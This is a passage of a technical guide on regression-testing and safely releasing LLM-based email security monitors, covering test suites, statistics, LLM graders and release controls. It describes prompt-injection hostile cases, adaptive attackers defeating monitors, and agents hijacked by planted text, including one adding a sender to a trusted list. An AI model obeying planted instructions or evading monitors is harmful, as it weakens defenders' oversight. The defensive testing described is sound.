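| Simulated attacks, several per technique | Authorised exercises on a test network | The monitor has a blind spot for a technique |
| Hard harmless cases | Alerts that analysts needed time to clear | The new version raises more false alarms |
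| Past misses | Incident reviews and samples of dismissed alerts | An old fault has returned |
| Malformed and oversized inputs | Broken emails and very long files, with and without an attack | A parser or length limit hides evidence |
| Cases that provoke refusals | Malicious code, and harmless research on the same subjects | The model refuses more often, or software treats a refusal as benign |
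| Hostile-input cases | Known attacks with planted text, each beside a clean copy | The planted text changes the verdict |

Past incidents are realistic, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover other cases, though exercise tools can leave traces that real attackers don't, such as the same test domain in every case. Past misses are in the suite because the monitor once failed on them, so recall on these cases is a poor guide to recall in general. The operator should therefore report results for each group separately and not treat recall across the whole suite as an estimate of live recall.

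The suite also needs easy attacks, because a suite of only borderline cases would miss failures on attacks that the old version caught with confidence. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice, maths and programming questions. They found that negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, were not fully explained by the old model's low confidence or by how difficult it found the questions. On one set of programming problems, each old model had solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those.

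A monitor should not be able to pass the suite by using a simple shortcut. In the alert-triage benchmark built by Tsegai and colleagues, two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have had 97.8% recall, slightly better than the researchers' own system, and no false alarms. If the benchmark also included harmless alerts from those rules, a monitor would have to use the evidence to tell them from attacks.

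For a monitor that investigates, each case also needs an environment the monitor can search. Stored tool results work only if the new version makes the same queries as the old one. Tsegai and colleagues instead replayed four days of recorded logs, with their original timestamps, into a working log platform. The agent could then run any search but could not access the correct answers. A SOC that copies this approach should also hide anything analysts learned after the alert, such as a later antivirus detection.

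### Labels, disputes and sensitive logs

The label on a case should come from evidence, such as a completed investigation or the record of an exercise, and not from the old monitor's verdict. Otherwise, a new version would lose points for correcting the old one's mistakes. Two analysts can label each case separately, and a third can decide where they disagree. Each case's record should include who labelled it, why they chose that label, and what kind of attack the case contains.

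Even a few wrong labels can distort the results. If 8 of 400 cases labelled as attacks are harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to have 98% recall, and a version that repeats the labelling error will look better than one that doesn't. The labelling method can cause such errors. Tsegai and colleagues followed a convention that counts an alert as harmless if it matches no recorded attack step, so an alert for an attack step missing from the records would be labelled harmless. A person should therefore check the cases where a good monitor repeatedly disagrees with the label.

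The evidence can't settle some disputes. Three of the 225 attack alerts in the same benchmark came from log lines that were identical, except for the time and process number, to lines with the opposite label. Only the surrounding activity might distinguish them. For such a case, the operator can accept "needs review" as the correct verdict or move it to a disputed group that doesn't count towards recall. Changes to verdicts in that group are still worth recording.

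The suite also collects some of the organisation's most sensitive data, including employees' mail and details of past break-ins. Software can replace real names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones, using the same replacement throughout a case. The replacements must preserve the relationships that make the case an attack. If a phishing domain differs from a supplier's by one letter, the invented pair must differ by one letter too. Running both versions of the case several times shows whether the replacements changed the verdict.

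Zhou recommends planting fictitious names and record numbers in test data and searching for them wherever they shouldn't appear. This can reveal, for example, that a test copies private text into a log that many people can read. The suite should have access limits and deletion dates, as live evidence does. Hostile cases should also be stored separately, because a coding assistant that reads the test folder could follow instructions planted in them.

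### Keep part of the suite hidden and retire old cases

Part of the suite has to stay out of tuning, like the final set in the prompt tests. The operator can keep perhaps a fifth of the suite hidden, with the same mix of attacks as the open part, and give it to someone who doesn't edit the prompt. That person runs it only on versions that are otherwise ready for release and reports the counts for each class. If the team needs to read a failed case to understand it, the case moves to the open part and a new one replaces it. As before, near-copies from one attack campaign must all stay in the same part.

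Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes two ways a suite can go wrong. Old cases can stop covering what the system now does, or developers can write cases to suit answers the system already gives. Over four weeks, the main test suite for a marketing assistant grew from 59 to 133 cases, and the pass rate tended to fall. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests. That is plausible, but a worse assistant would also lower the overall pass rate. The operator can tell these causes apart by versioning the suite and running the old and new monitors on the same cases.

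A case is stale if it no longer resembles anything the monitor could receive, for example because the organisation has replaced the product that wrote the log. The operator should remove stale cases, near-duplicates and cases with labels that nobody can defend. An attack isn't stale just because every version catches it, since an update can make the monitor miss easy cases. The operator should archive removed cases and record why they were removed, because an old technique can come back.

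The operator can test the suite by planting a fault. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes tests of a support-ticket system, including a version that lacked key safety rules. That version's policy score fell by 97 points on one set of 60 tickets and by 93 on another, so the tests easily caught it. A subtler change that shifted where tickets went also failed, but on one set the policy score fell by only 2 points, or about one ticket in 60. A limit strict enough to catch a drop that small might also reject an unchanged version by chance. A SOC could plant an instruction to trust internal mail and check that recall falls on attacks from stolen accounts.

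### Score each stage and each class of attack

A wrong verdict can start at any stage, so the suite should score the stages separately. Suppose a case contains a fake invoice from someone posing as a supplier:

- **Parsing:** the suspicious reply address reaches the model.
- **Investigation:** the agent looks up the supplier's real domain.
- **Verdict:** the monitor answers "suspicious" or "malicious" in the correct field.
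- **Summary:** the report names the employee who received the email and mentions the mismatched address. It doesn't claim that anyone paid the invoice.
- **Action:** the monitor recommends quarantining the email and doesn't try to isolate a machine.

Ordinary software can check the required fields, the tool calls and the action. It should accept any summary that states the required facts, however it is worded. Zhou likewise tests whether a new answer breaks a rule, rather than comparing it word for word with the old one. The format still matters when another program reads the answer. Chishti and colleagues found that some Claude models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. As in the prompt tests, the suite should use the live parser and count format failures separately from missed attacks.

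The suite also has to score attacks and harmless items separately. In a test reported in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97.1% accuracy), but its one error was missing one of the five attacks, so recall was only 80%. Five attacks are too few to measure recall precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

Overall recall can also hide failures on rare classes of attack. The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues has 126 alerts from searches for hidden web directories, 94 from scans of WordPress sites, three from service scans and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. A monitor could miss the last two, which are probably the most dangerous, and lose less than one percentage point of recall.

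*CASPER* (2026) cites Ma and colleagues' argument for judging regressions by "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. For a SOC, one slice might be "fake invoices from compromised suppliers". Each slice needs enough varied cases for a drop to be visible.

### Compare the two versions case by case

Suppose both versions run on the same 400 attacks. The old one catches 380 and the new one catches 376.

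| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches it** | 366 | 14 |
| **Old version misses it** | 10 | 10 |

Recall has fallen from 95% to 94%. The 14 negative flips and 10 gains show how that happened, and McNemar's exact test uses only these 24 changed cases. As *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) explains, it is a binomial test on the cases where the two results differ. If neither version were better, each changed case would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss:

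p = 2 × P(at least 14 heads in 24 tosses) ≈ 0.54

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so the test gives no good evidence that recall has changed. It doesn't show that the versions are equally good either, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 3.4 points to a gain of about 1.4. A pass rule of "no significant difference" would therefore be unsafe, and a small suite would make it even easier to pass. The operator could instead set the largest loss it will accept and check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

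The 14 lost detections need review whatever the p-value, because the significance test gives every attack equal weight. If the 14 losses are all stolen administrator accounts and the 10 gains are all crude spam, the new version is much worse for the organisation. An analyst should rerun the 14 cases, read the monitor's answers and group the failures by cause. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. Here it is 14 of 380, or 3.7%.

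A smaller change in recall can be stronger evidence of a problem. If a new version loses 10 of 1,000 attacks and gains one, recall falls by only 0.9 points, but p is about 0.01. *A Capitulation Direction*, which studies how models change their answers when users push back, reports a similar pattern. Two kinds of pushback changed answers at overall rates less than one point apart, but among the questions where only one kind changed the answer, one did so about three times as often as the other.

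Model updates commonly seem to improve many answers and worsen many others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of a small Llama model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but results reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably declined on 10.3%. An update of a small Qwen model improved results on 15.3% and worsened them on 12.7%. Randomly swapping the version labels could produce a decline as large as Qwen's, so the Llama result is stronger evidence. Neither test used security data.

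Testing many attack classes separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *RAGFlip* (2026), which applies McNemar's test to changes in the component that finds documents, uses the Holm correction to account for this. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, the next below about 0.56%, and so on. The correction helps a team avoid blaming a new version for chance results, but it also makes real losses harder to confirm. It should therefore apply to claims about a class, not to the decision to have an analyst look at the lost attacks.

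### How many attacks are enough?

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks, it still has a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row. Zero misses in 300 cases therefore allows a miss rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. The general formula for zero misses in n cases is

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For a SOC that faces 20 attacks a day, a miss rate of 1% means a missed attack every five days. A pass rule of "no misses in 300" can't show that the miss rate is lower than that. If the rule allows one miss, the suite needs about 470 attacks to show the same 1% limit. For a class with only 20 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% after a perfect score. These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble the attacks the monitor will face.

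Detecting a fall in recall takes more cases than many teams expect. Suppose the old version catches 95% of attacks and the new one 90%, and each runs on a different sample. A two-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 435 attacks per version for 80% power. Even with that many, it would find no significant difference one time in five.

Running both versions on the same attacks usually reduces the number of attacks needed, because differences in difficulty between the samples no longer matter. If 7% of the attacks are caught only by the old version and 2% only by the new one, recall also falls by five points, but about 280 shared attacks are enough to detect the fall. The test would need more attacks if more results changed in both directions, because gains and losses that cancel out make the fall harder to detect.

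*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. Its suggestion that such a set can detect regressions with statistical confidence holds only for large regressions. Even if all 200 cases were attacks, comparing two separate samples of that size would reveal a fall in detection rate from 95% to 90% less than half the time. The paper notes that its own small suites don't estimate reliability in live use. A SOC can use a small set to catch obvious mistakes during editing and run the full suite before release. Most SOCs won't have 280 attacks in every class, so for the rarer classes they'll need to rely on reading individual losses.

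### Run each case more than once

Run-to-run variation affects every comparison, so each case should run at least three times on each version. The rule for combining the three results makes a large difference:

| Chance of catching the attack in one run | Caught in all three runs | Caught in at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |

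Requiring the monitor to catch an attack in all three runs is a good way to find unreliable detections, because an attack that it catches 90% of the time passes only 73% of the time. But requiring this of every attack is too strict a pass condition for a whole suite. If a monitor catches each of 100 attacks 99% of the time, it has only a 5% chance of catching all of them in all three runs, so the operator would reject an unchanged monitor almost every time.

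The majority rule has the opposite weakness. It passes the 90% case 97% of the time, although the live monitor would miss that attack one time in ten. A majority of three therefore works for comparing versions but overstates live recall. Operators can estimate live recall by averaging the results of all the individual runs. They should count a majority result as a detection only if the live monitor also takes a majority of three runs.

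Cacioli compared repeated runs with the usual single run at temperature zero. The single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the questions it marked as changed had not reliably changed. The abstract wrongly describes the second figure as a share of the unchanged questions. The repeated runs used a higher temperature, which may explain some of the disagreement. An operator should run the suite with the live monitor's settings.

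As with the daily check set, the operator has to allow for the normal flip rate. If two sets of runs on the old version already differ by 12 losses and 12 gains, then 14 losses and 10 gains between the old and new versions are unremarkable. If the new version misses an important attack that the old one caught, the analyst can run both versions on it 20 more times. If the old version catches it 18 times and the new one 10 times, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1.4% of the time. The earlier runs shouldn't be included in these totals, because the analyst chose the case for its unusual result.

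Three runs of a 1,000-case suite at 5,000 tokens per case use 15 million tokens for each version. At about $3 per million tokens, the price assumed for the daily check set, that costs roughly $45. Labelling the cases and reviewing the failures will normally cost far more.

### Count techniques, not just hostile cases

For cases with planted text, the variety of techniques matters more than the number of cases. Suppose 260 of 300 hostile cases are rewordings of one technique, and the monitor catches all of them. The other 40 cases cover eight techniques, and the monitor catches half of the cases for each. It then catches 280 of 300 cases, or 93%, but its average catch rate across the nine techniques is only 56%, and an attacker can choose any of the eight that it often misses.

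Counting rewordings as separate cases also overstates the statistical evidence. If each technique either always works or never works, 300 cases built on nine techniques amount to nine independent observations. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% on new techniques, rather than 1%, even if the nine were a fair sample of what attackers might try.

In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues reported in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection of attacks can also be worse for training. They used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack small agents on 560 practice tasks. They then trained the agents on the successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training on correct actions, and tested them against three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three hijacked. PISmith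 always supplied the larger collection.

| Model and training | Trained on the larger collection | Trained on the smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap of 19 to 11 about one time in ten. The two collections were also almost the same size for Llama (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), though they differed more for Qwen (7,132 and 4,282).

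He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques. To test this, they had an LLM describe how each successful attack worked, without details of the task, and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. A second LLM graded how well those techniques explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer on Qwen, the score levelled off at about 0.20. A new tool that earned extra reward for attacks with unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.60. The explanation is plausible, but according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers have not checked the grader against human judgement and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

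The finding concerns the training of agents that carry out tasks, and doesn't show that a larger test suite weakens a security monitor. But a team that adjusts its prompt until the monitor resists hundreds of similar texts may make a comparable mistake. A better approach is to label each hostile case by the technique it uses to try to influence the model, such as a false claim of safety, a fake error or an attempt to provoke a refusal. The team can then report the number of techniques, the result for each and the worst result. Keeping some techniques entirely in the hidden part helps the team see whether a defence works beyond the examples they know.

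### Why a frozen attack set overstates safety

A fixed set contains attacks that someone wrote before seeing this version of the monitor, and the team then repairs the monitor until it resists them. An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure and keeps whatever works. The monitor could therefore pass every fixed case and still miss a small variation on one of them.

Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models that He and colleagues trained with their own method. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 attempts hijacked up to 10% of 40 tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose the 40 tasks from those where simple attacks had worked against an unprotected model. But the adaptive attackers used a small model to write their text, and a more capable one might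 have succeeded more often.

A SOC can supplement its fixed cases with an adaptive test, in which a tester or an automated tool gets a set number of attempts to get past the monitor, such as 250 per attack. The SOC should report that number with the result, because a finding that nothing got through means little without it. Zhou recommends turning successful attacks into permanent cases. This prevents old faults from returning, but those attacks then join the fixed cases, so the adaptive test has to start afresh for each major version.

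A test that shows the tester the monitor's verdicts may give them more information than a real attacker has. An outsider who sends a phishing email usually doesn't see the verdict. But attackers can buy the same product or practise on the same model, and they may learn from whether a stolen account keeps working. The operator can run the test with and without visible verdicts to see how much the feedback helps the tester.

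### Check the LLM that grades the answers

Comparing a verdict with its label doesn't need an LLM. Grading hundreds of summaries for meaning is slower work, and teams often give it to another model. The grader makes two kinds of error, rejecting good summaries and accepting bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort the result:

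share accepted = a × θ + (1 − b) × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of good summaries, a is the share of good summaries that the grader accepts, and b is the share of bad ones that it rejects. Suppose a is 90% and b is 70%. If the true share falls from 90% to 80%, the grader's figure falls only from 84% to 78%, which hides four of the ten lost points. If a and b are known, the operator can correct the figure:

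θ = (share accepted + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With 78% accepted, this gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 80%, the true value.

The correction fails if the grader treats the two versions differently. Suppose 85% of the old version's summaries are good and 83% of the new version's are. The new version writes more fluently, so the grader rejects only 50% of its bad summaries, compared with 70% of the old version's. The grader would then accept 81.0% of the old summaries and 83.2% of the new ones, making the worse version appear better.

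*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. Fiedler measures a grader's quality as a + b − 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's biology answers and 0.09 when grading the other's. The operator therefore has to check the grader on outputs from both versions.

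With this kind of error, adding test cases only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations and tests that 90% intervals built from uncorrected grades never contained the true value when the grader was strongly biased.

To check a grader, people grade a sample of summaries without knowing the grader's decision or which version produced each summary. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-graded answers give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected share of good answers is zero, so the example is a poor guide for a working monitor. In the example above, with 84% accepted, the same formula requires about 640 summaries if half are good and half are bad. A better split reduces this to about 430, including roughly 60 bad ones. If the monitor doesn't produce that many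 bad summaries, the operator can remove a key fact from some good ones, although these planted errors may be easier for the grader to detect than natural ones.

The people who label the sample also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a team treats these labels as the truth, it measures how well the grader agrees with the people, not how accurate the grader is. Two people should therefore label at least part of the sample separately.

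A grader that reads only the final text also misses failures elsewhere. In Maiorano's study, an LLM grader agreed with the automated release checks barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both were useful despite the low agreement, because the checks found slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which the grader couldn't see, and the grader found poor content that the checks had missed.

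Planted text can also influence the grader if the security monitor quotes it in a summary. The operator should give the grader a list of required facts, keep the original evidence out of its input where possible, and include hostile cases in the sample that people check. The grader's model and prompt also need fixed versions, because a change to either can make an unchanged monitor appear to improve or decline.

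## Approve, release and roll back changes

A regression suite protects detection only if a bad result can stop a release. Many security teams already have a colleague review each detection rule before it goes live, and they can withdraw the rule afterwards. Prompt edits need the same review and rollback because, like rules, they can suppress alerts.

It is hard to judge a prompt edit's effect by reading it. The instruction that Anthropic removed from Claude Code in April 2026 asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. The 3% drop appeared only after release, when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Claude Code is a programming tool, so the figure doesn't apply to detection, but a SOC could easily make the same edit because busy analysts like short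 reports.

### From proposal to closure

The analysts who use the imaginary email monitor ask for reports of at most 100 words. Record 41 is live, and the change would create record 42.

1. **Proposal.** An analyst writes down the change, the reason for it and the kinds of verdict it might affect.
2. **Difference between records.** Software compares records 41 and 42 field by field. Only the system prompt should differ. If someone has also updated the email parser, the team splits the work into two changes.
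3. **Risk class.** The engineer who runs the monitor assigns a class, which determines how much testing and whose approval the change needs.
4. **Second reviewer.** Someone who didn't write the edit reads the whole new prompt, not just the changed line, and considers how an attacker could benefit from it.
5. **Suite run.** Both records run on the full regression suite, including the hidden part if the change is otherwise ready.
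6. **Decision.** The approver compares the results with limits that the team set before the run, and records the reason for the decision.
7. **Shadow run.** The new version judges live evidence beside the old one, but nobody acts on its verdicts.
8. **Staged release.** The new version takes over 10% of alerts, then half, then all of them.
9. **Observation.** For two weeks, the team watches the daily check set, refusals and analysts' reversals, and keeps record 41 ready to restore.
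10. **Closure.** The team stores the results, sets a new baseline for the daily check set and removes any temporary permissions.

The risk class should depend on the worst verdict the change could cause, not on the length of the edit. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The draft covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures, but prompt tests suggest that the same is true of LLMs.

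| Class | Examples | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A new malicious domain in a fixed data field | Automatic format checks |
| Standard | New wording, a shorter report, another solved example | All ten steps, with a shadow run of three days |
| High | A new model or tool, a new exception for harmless activity, an easier threshold for closing alerts | All ten steps, with a shadow run of two weeks and the SOC manager's approval |

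A team that edits its prompt every few days can't run all ten steps each time. It can combine five edits into one release, but then has to find out which edit caused any loss. To do that, it can run the suite on the complete new prompt and on five versions that each leave out one edit. Three runs of a 1,000-case suite cost about $45, so testing all six versions three times costs roughly $270. The cause of a loss is harder to find when separate releases overlap. Anthropic's three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

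### Write access is control over detection

Anyone who can edit the monitor's prompt, trusted-sender list, saved lessons, thresholds, parsers or search index documents can decide which attacks it ignores. An attacker who steals an account with these rights can get past the monitor by adding an entry to the trusted-sender list, without having to fool the model.

A SOC can therefore let many people propose changes but allow only a release program to write to the live monitor. The program accepts a version only after the right person has approved it:

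| What changes | Who may propose it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, message template, saved lessons | Any analyst | A detection engineer who did not write the change |
| Trusted senders and lists of harmless activity | Analysts, or purchasing staff for suppliers | A detection engineer, who also sets an expiry date |
| Malicious domains and file hashes | The intelligence provider | Nobody in advance; software checks the format |
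| Model, tools, parsers, closing thresholds | The engineer who runs the monitor | The SOC manager, after a second engineer's review |
| Release limits | The SOC manager | The head of security |

The rule in the last row prevents someone who wants a release from relaxing the limits for it. Zhou similarly recommends dividing test design, execution and review among developers, an independent test group and subject experts. A SOC with only two engineers could ask a colleague in IT to be the second reviewer.

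Least privilege means giving each account only the rights it needs, and the NIST draft applies this rule to software services and AI agents as well as people. A monitoring agent should be able to read its prompt and lists but not change them. Otherwise, text planted in an email might cause it to add the sender to the trusted list. The university SOC's Companion lets analysts edit its system prompt from the chat screen, which is convenient in a research prototype. In a monitor that closes alerts, such an edit should affect only that analyst's investigation.

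The operator also needs to detect edits that bypass the procedure. A daily job can compare the hashes of the live files with the approved record and report any mismatch to someone without write access.

### Contracts and gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti et al., 2026) proposes three components for controlling model updates. A production contract sets measurable rules for the model's behaviour. A test suite groups cases by the risk they represent and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate then blocks the update, pending review, if any score breaks a rule. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, over 95% of the database tests must pass, every JSON answer must have a valid format, and the security tests must find no violations.

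The separate scores are useful for a security monitor because a gain on common phishing can't offset a loss on stolen accounts. But the evidence for the framework is thin. Chishti and colleagues call their manual trial on 25 programming prompts exploratory, and they report no score for any category or for the whole set. The trial therefore doesn't show that a gate would have blocked the harmful updates and let the others through.

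They also admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Their requirement that 100% of answers be in a valid format would often block a model that hadn't changed, because even a model that formats 99% of its answers correctly will usually make at least one mistake in 100 tries.

A release gate can't block an unannounced change by the provider, because the operator releases nothing. The operator has to detect the change with the daily check set and should respond when the results break a limit. The responses Chishti and colleagues list are adapting the prompt, changing the workflow, activating a fallback and testing again.

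### A sample gate for record 42

This gate covers the request for shorter reports. "Lost" attacks are those that the monitor caught under record 41 but missed under record 42. The largest plausible loss is the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall.

| Attack class | Cases | Lost | Gained | Largest plausible loss | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 200 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 points | 5 points | Pass |
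| Fake invoices | 108 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 points | 6 points | Pass |
| Malicious attachments | 80 | 4 | 0 | 10.6 points | 8 points | Blocked |
| Stolen internal accounts | 12 | 0 | 0 | Too few cases | No repeatable loss | Pass |

| Other measure | Limit | Record 42 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without a verdict | 8 of 400 | 6 | Pass |
| Harmless emails without a verdict | 10 of 1,000 | 5 | Pass |
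| Harmless emails flagged | 30 of 1,000 | 19 | Pass |
| Hostile cases | No technique starts to work | None did | Pass |

A gate that checked only total recall would have passed record 42. Across all 400 attacks, the change lost 12 detections and gained 8, and the largest plausible loss in recall was 3.3 points. The four detections lost on attachments aren't statistically significant on their own (p = 0.125), but the gate blocks the release because the team has to show that a large loss is unlikely, and it can't show that with four losses in 80 cases.

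The limits differ because small classes give wide intervals. With a 5-point limit for attachments, two chance losses and two chance gains would have blocked the release. The class with 12 cases is too small for any useful interval, so an analyst reruns and reads each lost attack instead.

Here the analyst might find that the agent saved words by describing only the first attachment in each email. The prompt's author could then limit the length of only the final report. The corrected prompt would become record 43 and go through the suite again.

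A release that breaks a limit is sometimes still worthwhile, for example because it catches a current campaign that the old version misses. The SOC manager may grant an exception for a standard change and the head of security for a high-risk one, but neither may approve an exception for a change they proposed. Each exception lists the attacks that the new version no longer catches, adds another check for them and expires after 30 days. Nobody may waive the rule that a missing verdict never counts as benign. In the preliminary draft of its cybersecurity profile for AI (December 2025), NIST similarly suggests that organisations identify which leaders approve and oversee AI-driven defence actions.

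### What a shadow run shows without labels

A shadow run lets the team measure refusals, unreadable answers, slow responses, failed tool calls and how often the two versions disagree, even without knowing which alerts are attacks. Some disagreement is run-to-run variation, so the team should also run the old version twice on a sample to measure that variation. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, running the new version alongside the old one uses about 50 million extra tokens a day, which is roughly $150 at the price assumed earlier.

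To find out which version is right, analysts have to label the alerts on which the two disagree. A new version that flags fewer alerts may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more attacks. Analysts already review everything that the live version flags, so the extra work is labeling the alerts that only the new version flags. At 60 of these a day and five minutes each, that would take 70 hours over two weeks.

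Suppose the analysts find these attacks:

| | New version flags it | New version dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version flags it** | 255 | 11 |
| **Old version dismisses it** | 7 | Unknown |

The new version caught 7 attacks that the old one missed, and missed 11 that the old one caught, so it caught four fewer overall. Attacks that both versions missed don't change this difference, but they do lower recall. If both missed 7 attacks, recall was 95.0% for the old version and 93.6% for the new one. If both missed 80, it was 75.4% and 74.2%. The shadow run is consistent with either case. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time, so these two weeks give little reason to prefer either version.

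The shadow version must be the exact build that the team will release. Anthropic at first could not reproduce one of the Claude Code bugs because two unrelated experiments hid it, and has since said that more of its staff will use the public build. The shadow version also needs read-only tools and its own usage quota, and must not save lessons. The run can't show how analysts respond to the shadow version's reports, because nobody acts on its answers.

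### Why a staged release cannot measure recall

A staged release limits the damage if the tests have missed a fault. In a SOC where 20 of the 10,000 daily alerts are real attacks, a version whose recall has fallen from 95% to 75% would miss four more attacks a day if it judged every alert. During a stage in which it judged only 10% of alerts, it would miss about two more every five days.

The same small share makes recall too slow to measure. The new version receives about two real attacks a day. Showing that it misses at most about 1% of attacks would take 300 attacks with no misses, or some 150 days. In its first week it receives about 14, and a version with only 85% recall would still catch all 14 about one time in ten. Analysts would also have to find the attacks it dismissed, and they normally never read what it dismisses.

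Adding 28 simulated attacks a day to the stage can fill the gap, bringing the total to about 300 in ten days. Unlike the regression suite, these attacks pass through the live parsers, tools and servers, so they can reveal a broken connection that stored test data would miss. They measure recall on simulated attacks only, so the team should report that figure separately from any estimate for real ones. Software has to recognise the simulated attacks by a tag the model can't see, so that it can stop containment actions against them and remove them before they reach analysts.

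False alarms are much easier to measure. In five days, the 10% stage covers about 5,000 harmless alerts. A 2% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 10, so a rise to 3% would be obvious. The team should assign alerts to the stage at random, because one department's mail may be easier to judge than another's.

Zhou recommends deciding in advance what would stop a limited release. For this monitor, the team could stop the release if the new version raises an alarm on more than 3% of harmless alerts over five days, if refusals double, or if it repeatedly misses a simulated attack that the old version always caught.

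### An urgent change during an attack

At 16:00 on a Friday, an analyst discovers that the monitor has dismissed 12 emails from a real supplier's hijacked account. In each, the attacker asks staff to pay invoices into a new bank account. More emails are arriving, and the normal procedure for changing the monitor would take weeks.

The safest quick fix is a rule in the mail system that holds every message from that supplier until an analyst has read it. The rule leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't affect how the monitor judges other mail, and deleting the rule fully reverses the change. If the supplier sends 40 emails a day, analysts will spend a little over three hours a day reading them.

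If the attackers start using other suppliers' accounts, the SOC may also need to edit the prompt. The engineer on call could add a sentence telling the monitor to rate any request to change payment details as at least suspicious. The emergency procedure should allow only edits meant to raise more alarms. Such edits could still make the monitor miss more attacks, since adding a second security instruction lowered recall in some of Litvak's tests.

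A second person therefore reviews the sentence by phone, and the engineer runs a short test. Badagi and colleagues advise adding an incident to the test set and confirming that the set catches the failure before deploying the fix. Here the engineer checks that record 41 still misses the 12 emails and that the edited version catches them. The engineer also runs the edited version on 100 attacks that record 41 reliably catches and on 100 harmless emails. If the edit had cut recall on those attacks to 90%, the test would almost certainly show at least one miss. At 99% recall, it would show none 37% of the time, so the full suite still has to run over the weekend.

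The edit gets its own record number and an end date 72 hours later. By then, the SOC manager must either send it through the normal procedure or restore record 41. Software should remind the manager but not restore record 41 automatically, because the attack may still be going on.

### A pinned model with 90 days left

The provider announces that it will withdraw the monitor's model in 90 days, about the notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. A possible schedule is:

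| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Save the old model's answers to the whole suite; run the candidate models with the current prompt |
| 8–30 | Adapt the prompt and parser to the best candidate |
| 31–40 | Run the full suite, including its hidden part, and decide |
| 41–54 | Shadow run beside the old model |
| 55–64 | 10% stage, with simulated attacks |
| 65–74 | Half of the alerts, then all of them |
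| 75–90 | Observation, while the old model is still available |

Badagi and colleagues consider changing the model and prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of change, and advise testing the new model with the existing prompts first. This shows which losses come from the model. The team wrote those prompts for a different model, so a poor result in the first week isn't a reason to reject the candidate. The new model has to pass the gate with prompts adapted to it.

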